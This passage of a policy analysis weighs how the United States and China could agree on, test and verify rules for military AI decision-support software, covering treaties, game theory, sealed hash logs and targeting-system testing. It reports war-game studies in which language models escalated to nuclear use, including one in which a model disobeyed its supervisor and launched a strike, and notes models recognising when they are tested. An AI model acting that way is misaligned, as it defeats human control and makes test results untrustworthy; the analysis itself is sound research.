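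5. *A treaty.* In the United States, ratification requires two-thirds of the Senate. The physicist Jürgen Altmann recalls what this can mean for arms control: the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 after a debate in which verification was a major issue, and the country still has not ratified it (Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*).

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is a fairly weak commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander think that Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to announce it, because each government would have kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons anyway. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* would not call it an agreement, only evidence that the two countries have the same intent. The Shenzhen understanding does not yet count as even the weakest form of commitment, because only the American side has stated it.

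### What legal force would add

Most calls for binding rules concern subjects related to decision-support systems rather than the systems themselves. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a formal commitment from the major nuclear powers, "ideally a binding agreement", to keep human control over nuclear use. Altmann wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons by requiring a responsible human to control every attack. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, comes closest to decision support. It warns that language models have produced overconfident targeting recommendations and calls for commitments that other countries can verify.

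In a reply to Sisson, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua described the lack of a binding AI treaty as one feature of the security dilemma between the United States and China. Xiao proposed exploring an authoritative mechanism under the UN to regulate how states behave with AI, but recommended only incremental steps for the bilateral relationship.

The most familiar argument for a binding agreement is that it is more likely to last. A voluntary text can lose influence even if no one cancels it. The Trump administration, for example, has not rescinded the voluntary 2023 Political Declaration but seems to give it little attention, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body.

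But treaties can end too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). A voluntary principle, meanwhile, has survived a change of president. In the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress wrote that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration reaffirmed this policy in May 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The example is limited, however, because no president has had a reason to want the opposite. The image rule would take up officers' time every day, and burdensome commitments like this most need protection from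 being dropped by the next government.

A second argument for a treaty is that it would give each government a reason to write the rule into its procurement documents. Officials who buy software work from laws, regulations and contract terms, and can ignore a summit statement. Yet governments can change those documents without a treaty. The Pentagon could add the image rule to Maven's contract, and at least one of its AI contracts reportedly requires human oversight already. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, so an order from the commission would probably have more effect than a treaty clause negotiated by the foreign ministry. However, the office that adds a national rule can also delete it, and the other country would have no standing to complain.

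The third argument is that a binding agreement gives both sides a clear test of breach. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) explains that verification between states starts from an agreed protocol, and each party then judges whether the behaviour it observes is consistent with it. Without a protocol, an American official who suspects that Chinese officers are approving targets they have not seen has nothing to compare the evidence with.

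Clarity depends mostly on drafting, however, and a joint declaration can be as precise as a treaty. But because a treaty is legally binding, it can make refusing a check a violation in itself, whereas a government can decline a check under a voluntary arrangement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study for the RAND research institute, mentions this treaty option.

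### Why many experts advise against it

Some people who want more contact with China oppose binding limits. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, welcomes talks about crisis channels and even a consensus on military systems, but is subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that binding agreements with effective enforcement are probably impossible for now and would treat one as a bonus. Sheehan prefers "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does.

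Both governments are also wary. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance, and argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, according to The Straits Times.

One objection to a binding agreement is that software is hard to inspect. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compare this with a problem from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI offers no comparable physical measurement, since a headquarters server looks the same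 whether it runs a tested model or an untested one. Altmann adds that armies would find inspections of their weapons' software far too intrusive, and that they could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

Altmann proposes checking afterwards what people did with the software, instead of trying to establish in advance what it can do. This suits decision support well because the image rule governs an officer's conduct, which leaves records that an inspector could check without seeing any code.

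Fujimoto and Benz also report the objection that AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate. The Pentagon removed Claude from Maven within months, whereas a treaty can take years. A clause that named a model or a maximum error rate could be out of date before it took effect. A rule that every new model must pass the old one's tests would last longer, and the governments could put numerical limits in an annex that a joint commission updates. These measures would work less well if software started doing something nobody foresaw, such as negotiating with the other side's software.

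R Street worries most about losing an advantage, based on two historical cases. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, after the other navies had spent a decade planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

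The naval case is a poor guide to decision support because a country that has not built battleships needs years to catch up, while an army can stop testing its software and reviewing its targets almost immediately. If China abandoned the rule, the United States would have lost little by following it. The biological case is more worrying because the cheating was hidden. The convention has never had a formal verification system, so the case is a strong argument against relying on a promise that nobody can check. Fujimoto and Benz note that decades of negotiation have failed to produce such a system, partly because most of the research also has peaceful uses. Limits on military software would be hard to verify for the same reason.

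In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire, a former Biden administration official, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. McGuire recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. But MacCarthy and Schonander quote McGuire as wanting agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Sheehan rejects the idea of a bargain, arguing that a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly. This is a serious concern for a rule on human review, because an army could easily meet its literal requirements by having officers click through images without examining them.

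The hardest objection to answer is that verification exposes secrets. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. Daley argues that the same problems reinforce one another in AI. More assurance exposes more secrets, protecting the secrets leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more assurance.

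American officials sometimes confirm China's suspicions on this point. At an event in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, defended the AI talks as a way to see where China was going, learn its vulnerabilities and find out how to exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese officer who read her remarks would have good reason to refuse a visit. The only useful response is to choose checks that reveal little and accept that some doubt will remain.

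### Lonergan's case for confidence-building measures

Lonergan avoids part of this dispute by asking what the two governments are trying to achieve. A limit on AI would force them to give up some military advantage to reduce the danger. Confidence-building measures could make an accident less likely to lead to war without changing the balance of power.

It would therefore be fairer to judge the September 2026 dialogue and incident channel by Lonergan's test, whether they reduce misunderstanding, than as failed arms control. Bessent described their purpose in similar terms, as "moving from opaque to more transparency". Lonergan looks to the Cold War for lessons but warns that today's rivalry and the nature of AI bring new difficulties. One is that the two governments fear somewhat different things. Chinese officials also see AI as a threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, so talks about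 "risks" could spend a lot of time on matters unrelated to targeting.

Several other groups also favor steps that don't require a treaty. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* argues that states can take many steps through bilateral understandings without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. Tsinghua CISS proposes confidence-building measures for AI-enabled cyber incidents, along with voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. In Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, three CNAS researchers don't ask for a treaty but suggest that Trump and Xi order their governments to work out how to implement and verify the nuclear pledge.

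Lawfare observes that voluntary measures have come back because treaties are now hard to create or even maintain. But CNAS (2024) found that successful voluntary measures have been rare, and saw the most promise in verifiable ones that build on existing safety rules at sea and in the air. Decision-support software has no such rules to build on.

Transparency does not oblige anyone to improve, which is the larger problem for a minimum standard. China could truthfully tell the United States that its officers approve targets in three seconds. That would help American planners, but the officers would keep approving targets that quickly. Lonergan's approach is right for the incident channel and for a first exchange of testing rules, but the standard needs at least a joint declaration that states what each army must do.

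### When restraint pays

A simple game theory model helps show when such a declaration could hold without legal force. Each government either restrains itself, by testing its software and reviewing its targets, or hurries and skips these steps. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. Each cell lists the American result first.

| | China restrains itself | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
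| **The US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **The US hurries** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be Washington's estimate of the probability that China restrains itself. Restraint then gives the United States 3*p* on average, and haste gives 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as haste when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, which means *p* is at least one half. Self-interest can therefore justify restraint for either government if it thinks the other is at least as likely as not to keep its word.

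If the gain from hurrying alone rises from 2 to 4, haste gives 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than restraint. However much Washington trusts Beijing, it does better by hurrying. Beijing reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described at A Coruña. Between these two cases, restraint quickly comes to require more trust. A gain of 2.5 requires a two-thirds probability that the other side will show restraint, and a gain of 3 requires certainty.

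The first table applies to most of a standard for decision support. An army that fields an untested detector saves a few months, but it then wastes missiles on lorries and may start a fight it did not want. Because the army wants accurate software for its own sake, it gains little by hurrying. The second applies to a rule that slows attacks during a war. If one side spends two minutes on each target and the other spends three seconds, the slower side may lose its launchers before it can use them. Rules on testing, training and records are therefore likely to last longer than a minimum review time that applies during a battle.

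How much leaders think they would gain by getting ahead also matters. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times, which makes sense only if a country gains little by hurrying alone. Trump's remark in the same week that whoever wins SI wins suggests that he expects a very large gain from getting there first. Daley makes a related point that a country that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to join limits on training the most advanced models. A president who thinks this way about all military software would reject even a testing rule that was easy to follow.

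Verification can make restraint the better choice again. Suppose a government gains 4 from hurrying alone, but two times in three the other side quickly discovers this and starts hurrying too, which cuts the gain to 1. Hurrying then yields an average of 2, the figure in the first table, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the gain from hurrying alone were 10, the average with the same checks would be 4, and hurrying would still be the better choice. Verification therefore helps when governments are moderately tempted to hurry, but not when one believes it is about to win outright.

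### Five ways to check

The available methods differ in how much they prove and in how much they give away.

| Method | What it proves | What it reveals | How an army could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The government has stated a rule | The rule | Follow a different, secret rule |
| Demonstration | The system and crew can work as described | Screens, staffing and working pace | Rehearse, or use a special version |
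| Joint test on unclassified data | One model's error rate on those data | The model's strengths and weaknesses | Enter a different model, or train it on the test |
| Inspection of records | What the army's files contain about past decisions | Tactics, intelligence sources and mistakes | Forge files or leave some out |
| Log sealed by a published hash | Nobody changed the file after the sealing date | Very little until someone opens an entry | Record false entries, or use a second system without a log |

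Declarations are easy to make, and War on the Rocks notes that there is no simple way to verify a state's pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. They are still worth having because journalists, defectors and intelligence agencies can compare what they find with the published rule. Sheehan adds that experts who talk for long enough can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if they cannot predict what it will do.

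A *demonstration* would let each army's officers watch the other's headquarters staff handle simulated targets. The visitors could time the reviews and slip in a few false targets to see whether anyone rejects them. Unlike an examination of code, this would test the crew as well as the software. But the crew would know they were being watched, and the hosts could return to three-second approvals the next day.

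A *joint test* would run each army's detector on the same commercial satellite images. An army might learn the answers in advance, but hardware could reduce this risk. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would hide the model from the testers and the test from the developers, so that both learn only the result. Researchers have built a prototype of this kind of test with existing secure chips. Another difficulty is that language models are increasingly able to recognize when they are being tested. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that measured performance can only show that further investigation is needed.

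An army could also score well on the test with one model and use another the next day. Cryptography could partly solve this problem. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method in which the developer publishes a short code that uniquely represents the model, and can later prove that this model produced a particular output without revealing how the model works. In principle, an army could use this method to show that the detector that passed the test also nominated particular targets.

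*Inspection of records* means sending people to read test reports, training certificates and approval files. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres and chip stores as possible now, but labour-intensive and not continuous. Inspecting a targeting headquarters would be politically harder. A single file can reveal what a satellite can see, which radio signals an army intercepts and how often its officers are wrong. Blacking out these details might also remove the evidence of a proper review.

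Inspecting equipment would not help much with decision-support systems. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests checking whether a military system contains AI chips and which functions they control. This could be informative for a missile, where a chip wired to the release mechanism is suspicious, but the same chips in a headquarters might be doing routine work such as sorting emails.

### How a sealed log works

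Sealed logs come closest to solving Daley's problem, because the army can keep its records secret at the time and prove later that it has not rewritten them. They rely on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed the method in 2013 for remotely operated weapons. It could be adapted to the image rule as follows.

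1. For each target, the headquarters records the image on the officer's screen, how long it was open, the software version, the decision and the officer's identity.
2. At the end of the day, a computer calculates one hash for the whole log. The army publishes this code or gives it to a trusted intermediary, and keeps the log.
3. Months later, when the information has lost its military value, the other side picks some entries, at random or because it suspects something.
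4. The army hands over those entries, and the other side checks that they match the published code.

The army can prove that one log entry is genuine without revealing the others. It can hash each entry separately, hash the resulting codes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until only one code is left. For a log of 200 targets, it would hand over the chosen entry and eight codes. Each entry should also contain a long random number, because otherwise a rival could guess the contents of a short entry, hash the guess and see whether the codes match.

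Random checks on a log like this can be effective. Suppose officers never opened the image for 10 of the 200 targets. If the other side examines 20 entries chosen at random, it has about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10. That is roughly the two-in-three detection rate that made restraint the better choice in the model.

The calculation assumes that the log was accurate when the army sealed it. A hash proves that nobody has changed a file since then, but a false entry can also have a valid hash. Altmann's design deals with this by keeping two records, one at the operator's console and one on the weapon. The console record includes video of the operator's hands on the controls, and its time stamp must be earlier than the one on the weapon's record. Investigators would also look for implausible patterns, such as reactions too fast for a person or more groups of drones than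 the available operators could control.

Decision support is harder to cover, because the software's advice may lead to a strike by a piloted aircraft or an artillery battery that keeps no record to compare with the software's log. Still, the other side could choose a strike that is visible in satellite images and ask for its log entry. If the army had no entry, it would have to explain why. An entry showing that the officer had the image open for only one second may be enough to show that the review was inadequate, though no log can show that the officer was thinking while the image was open.

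Altmann notes that sealed records of attacks could build confidence before any treaty exists, with an intermediary holding the codes. Altmann estimates that the records would cost almost nothing compared with the weapons, since armies already routinely record remote attacks, and sees political will as the main problem. It is hard to imagine the Pentagon giving Chinese officials log entries from the war with Iran, so logs from an exercise with invented targets and commercial images would be a more realistic start.

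### Why research on data centres helps only a little

Researchers have done a lot of work on verifying AI agreements since 2023, but most of it concerns the computing needed to train and run the most powerful models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to enforce the caps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a computing cluster's data traffic in a way both parties could trust.

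Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of what such methods could achieve. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. Their study covers activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It does not necessarily cover small models or deployments, which they say may often be enough for narrow military uses.

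A launcher detector is a small model of this kind and could run on a single workstation, without the power lines and cooling that make a large data centre visible. The nature of the image rule is an even bigger obstacle to verification. Machines can measure whether training stays within a computation limit, but even a perfect record of every calculation in the building would not show whether an officer looked at the picture, as the rule requires.

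The research applies better to the language models that now draft plans in systems such as Maven, because training them takes thousands of chips. Inspectors might one day confirm that a developer tested a new model before release. But the copy that a headquarters uses is a small deployment, and Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and interviews to be unreliable there because so few people would know about a violation. They think chip features and network taps might work even for deployments this small, but neither army is likely to let its rival attach a device to a classified targeting network.

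Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, checking that declared activities follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones, and this division also applies to decision-support systems. Joint tests and sealed logs help with the first task. The second would require finding any headquarters that uses unlogged software, and for that governments would still have to depend mainly on their intelligence agencies. A US–China standard could therefore give each side fair confidence about the systems the other declared, but much less about any others.

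There is too little basis for a treaty now, but enough for a joint declaration with precise duties. Each government would write these duties into its own military regulations and test them with sealed logs from exercises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that leaders strongly support cooperation, which they currently do not. Panda thinks politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification too, but advises preparing the technical work even when an agreement seems unlikely. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. It remained unratified for years while Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990 with a new protocol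 on verification.

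## Writing the testing requirements

The testing part of a joint declaration would set out what an army must show before its officers use a decision-support system. Since existing texts leave "rigorous" testing undefined, a usable minimum standard would have to specify the test, the conditions and the pass mark. These are fairly easy to define for a detector that labels images and much harder for a language model that drafts plans.

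### Six requirements

The launcher detector's approval should begin with a stated purpose and limits, such as use only on satellite images of open ground without snow. It should also specify what officers may do with the result, because sending a drone for a closer look requires much less accuracy than proposing a strike.

The army then has to test the detector on unfamiliar and deceptive data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the "brittleness" of AI models, whose performance often drops quickly in conditions outside their training data, even when the differences would seem irrelevant to a person. Engineers can make this worse by repeatedly adjusting a model until it does well at one test site, because it may then do badly even in places that were in its training data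 but not in its tests. For example, a system tested only in temperate Europe may perform poorly in East Asia. Testers should therefore withhold some images from the developers and choose them from the region where the army expects to fight.

An enemy, unlike bad weather, adapts to a detector. It can leave a plywood launcher in a field or hide a real one under a lorry's tarpaulin. To mislead a language model, it can plant false reports on the websites that the model summarizes. A red team, a group whose job is to make the system fail, should try such tricks before an enemy does.

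*Calibrated confidence* means that the system's scores match how often it is right. If the detector gives 300 objects a score of 90 percent, about 270 of them should be launchers. If only 150 are, an officer who trusts the score will approve many targets that are not launchers.

*Dated sources* matter most for language models, which can merge a three-year-old report with yesterday's radio intercept in one fluent sentence. A building that was a barracks when the report was written may be a clinic now, so the officer should see the date of each source.

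Logs can help one government check another, but an army also needs them to check its own systems. If a log records the software version, the inputs and the score, and analysts later add what the object turned out to be, engineers can compare the system's performance in the field with its performance in the test.

The last requirement is a *fresh test after each update*. New instructions to a language model or a new data source should count as updates, since either can change the output even if the model stays the same. This requirement could build on existing American policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is meant to stop suppliers from interfering with military operations, but it would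 also help the military know when to retest, because changes would need approval first.

### Ten launchers among 10,000 tracks

Suppose a surveillance network follows 10,000 objects, or tracks, and 10 of them are hostile launchers. The detector flags 99 percent of the launchers (its sensitivity) and 1 percent of everything else (its false-alarm rate).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
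| Hostile | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

The detector finds about 10 launchers and raises about 100 false alarms. Because launchers are rare, only 9 percent of its alarms are correct, even though its maker could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tracks were launchers, the same detector would produce 990 true alarms and 90 false ones, and 92 percent of its alarms would be correct.

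The rarity of real targets also affects calibration. Engineers often test on a collection in which half the images show a target, and 99 percent of this detector's alarms would be right in such a test. A confidence score based on that test would be badly wrong in peacetime, when hostile tracks are rarest and a mistaken strike could start a war. The problem is even more severe for warnings of nuclear attack. The standard should therefore require the army to state how rare it expects real targets to be and to report what share of alarms would be correct at that rate.

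To make half the alarms correct in the original case, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent. They could also add a second sensor. If it wrongly confirmed only one in 100 of the false alarms, about one false alarm would remain, along with nearly all the true ones. But this works only if the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, and a good decoy that also sends out the right radio signal would fool both.

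The army also needs enough trials to show that an error rate is low. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of running *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the army needs a run of successes that would happen no more than 5 percent of the time if the rate were 1 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 percent requires 299 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent requires 2,995. The required number of trials is roughly three divided by the error rate.

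A system that fails once in the 299 trials has not met the standard. The army could plan a longer test of 473 trials that allows one failure, but it must choose the length in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding trials until the results happened to pass.

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Many pictures of one truck taken on one afternoon amount to little more than a single trial. Each approved condition also needs its own test, so showing a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent in four kinds of terrain would take 11,980 images of harmless objects. A computer can process these images in minutes, but people have to collect and label them. They should also replace some after each update so that developers cannot tune the system to the test.

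The "75% safety level" in DefenseScoop's account of the unofficial talks could have meant the share of launchers found, the share of harmless objects correctly ignored, or the share of alarms that were correct. For the detector described above, those figures are 99, 99 and 9 percent.

### Language models in war games

A proposed plan has no correct answer to check it against, so researchers have put language models into simulated crises and recorded their choices. In an influential early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for invented nations, in scenarios that included invasions and cyberattacks. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five showed statistically significant escalation early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally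 chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

These models are now outdated, but later ones have behaved similarly. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Better reasoning did not remove the danger, and in some simulations a model disobeyed its supervisor's orders and launched a nuclear strike.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, made the game more demanding. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the stated intention. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and notified only the side that had made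 the move.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents made its already extreme choices worse. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the results do not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other features of the scenarios. Each model also appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so one appearance changes its percentage by about seven points. The game also had winners, which gave the models a reason to keep fighting that a cautious government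 might not have.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of an interactive game, which allowed a much larger sample. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios. The team varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, then put each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

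In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time but threatened to use them far more often. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models, so a developer's nationality is a poor predictor of how aggressive its model is. The rate also varied with the country the models advised, averaging 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

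The finding most relevant to a testing standard is that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once cannot tell whether another run would have given different advice.

Repeated runs would reveal this, but five are too few. If a model recommends an option one time in five, five runs have a 33 percent chance of missing it. With 14 runs, the chance falls below 5 percent. Testers should also reword the question and ask it in the language officers will use. Jensen and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, but they cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. An English-language test could therefore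 be a poor guide to how a model would advise Chinese officers.

A model can be consistent without having good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

Fewer studies compare models with humans. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was described. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, explaining that experts can disagree so sharply that a fair baseline would need a wide range of people. Payne's models played only against one another. Without a human comparison, a high rate of nuclear threats shows how a model behaves in the scenarios but not whether a human staff would do better.

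Simulations also cannot give the probability that a model would contribute to a real war, because nobody knows how closely the scenarios match real crises. In most of these studies, the model acted as the leader or picked from a fixed list, while a model inside a system like Maven summarizes reports and drafts options for people who can ignore it. Jensen and colleagues note that a model's instructions, documents and tools may also change its behaviour. Their results apply only to the versions they tested, and developers have released stronger models since. Passing a war game should therefore never be enough for approval, but unstable or reckless advice in one is a good reason to withhold approval until the army has tested the complete system.

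### The Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has tested AI-generated plans in a more practical setting, through experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It held the first in Las Vegas in April 2025. The War Zone reported on the results in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

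In the second trial, staff and software each planned how to strike a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. According to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced 10 in about eight seconds. That is about 320 seconds per plan for the staff and 0.8 for the software, which matches the 400-to-1 ratio that an Air Force general cited. But some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The general told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

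The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is more positive about the same trial. It says the software was about as accurate as the human teams after only two weeks of development. Both accounts can be true, because the human teams made mistakes too. The Air Force adds that a single adjustment would have raised one algorithm's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. This is encouraging for the developer, but it also shows how much a small update can change a system, for better or worse.

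The remaining errors are harder to manage when a system produces many solutions. Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be faulty, and spending one minute checking each of the 6,000 would take 100 hours.

The third trial had the best results. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, software took under a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, and the best machine solutions were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The colonel in charge said his team had observed no hallucinations, which Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted with the subtle errors in earlier tests.

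These figures are a serious argument against requiring software to be perfect. If humans produce valid plans less than half the time, withholding a better tool also causes mistakes. But the figures compare the best machine results with typical human ones, and they come from the service that is promoting the technology. The error rate is also less certain when there are fewer trials. If 97 of 100 plans are valid, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. If 970 of 1,000 are valid, the upper limit is about 4 percent.

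The trials also suggest how to write a rule for plans. Some mistakes can be checked definitively, such as sending an aircraft without enough fuel to return or relying on a camera that cannot see through cloud. The standard can set a pass mark for these, such as 299 plans with no impossible ones. Whether a strike is worth the risk of escalation is a matter of judgement, so the standard can only require the army to measure how much the advice varies and tell officers.

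### Does Directive 3000.09 cover decision support?

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and "semi-autonomous" weapon systems and excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, but their software may find potential targets, point them out to the operator and rank those selected.

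The directive therefore covers some decision-support software, depending on where it is installed. It applies to a tank's gunsight that highlights enemy vehicles for the gunner, but probably not to Maven when it highlights the same vehicles on a headquarters screen and an officer assigns one to an aircraft as a target. A lawyer could argue that Maven is part of a larger weapon system, because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate Pentagon dictionary. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that the official definition needs updating to include it.

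The directive requires the armed services to test their weapon systems in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. They must retest after changes to make sure that critical safety features still work, and monitor whether new surroundings call for more tests. Autonomous weapons outside a few defensive and non-lethal categories also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that senior review in cases of urgent military need.

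But the directive sets no pass marks. It assigns an under secretary to oversee the development of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The people who want to use the weapon can therefore influence what counts as acceptable.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text appears to have been published. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. One extra sentence could cover headquarters software that nominates targets, and would do more to regulate decision-support systems than most international texts so far.

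The White House also gave the military and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing AI. If the Pentagon releases an unclassified version, American negotiators could take it to the talks. But the memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay".

Other Pentagon documents fill some of the gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers more than weapons, but it isn't binding. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 governs software that programmers write with AI. Teams must treat AI-written code as unverified and record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to create or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Targeting software needs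 the same kind of record.

The US military's targeting doctrine is changing faster than its testing rules. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision approved in April 2026 anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not provide.

### Where other rules overlap

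JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, applies to AI across British defence, including decision support, so Britain does not have the same gap as the United States. NATO's 2021 principles also cover all military AI, and their wording on defined uses and testing is almost the same as in the Pentagon's 2020 principles and the Political Declaration. Allies would therefore have few objections to a US–China text built on these ideas.

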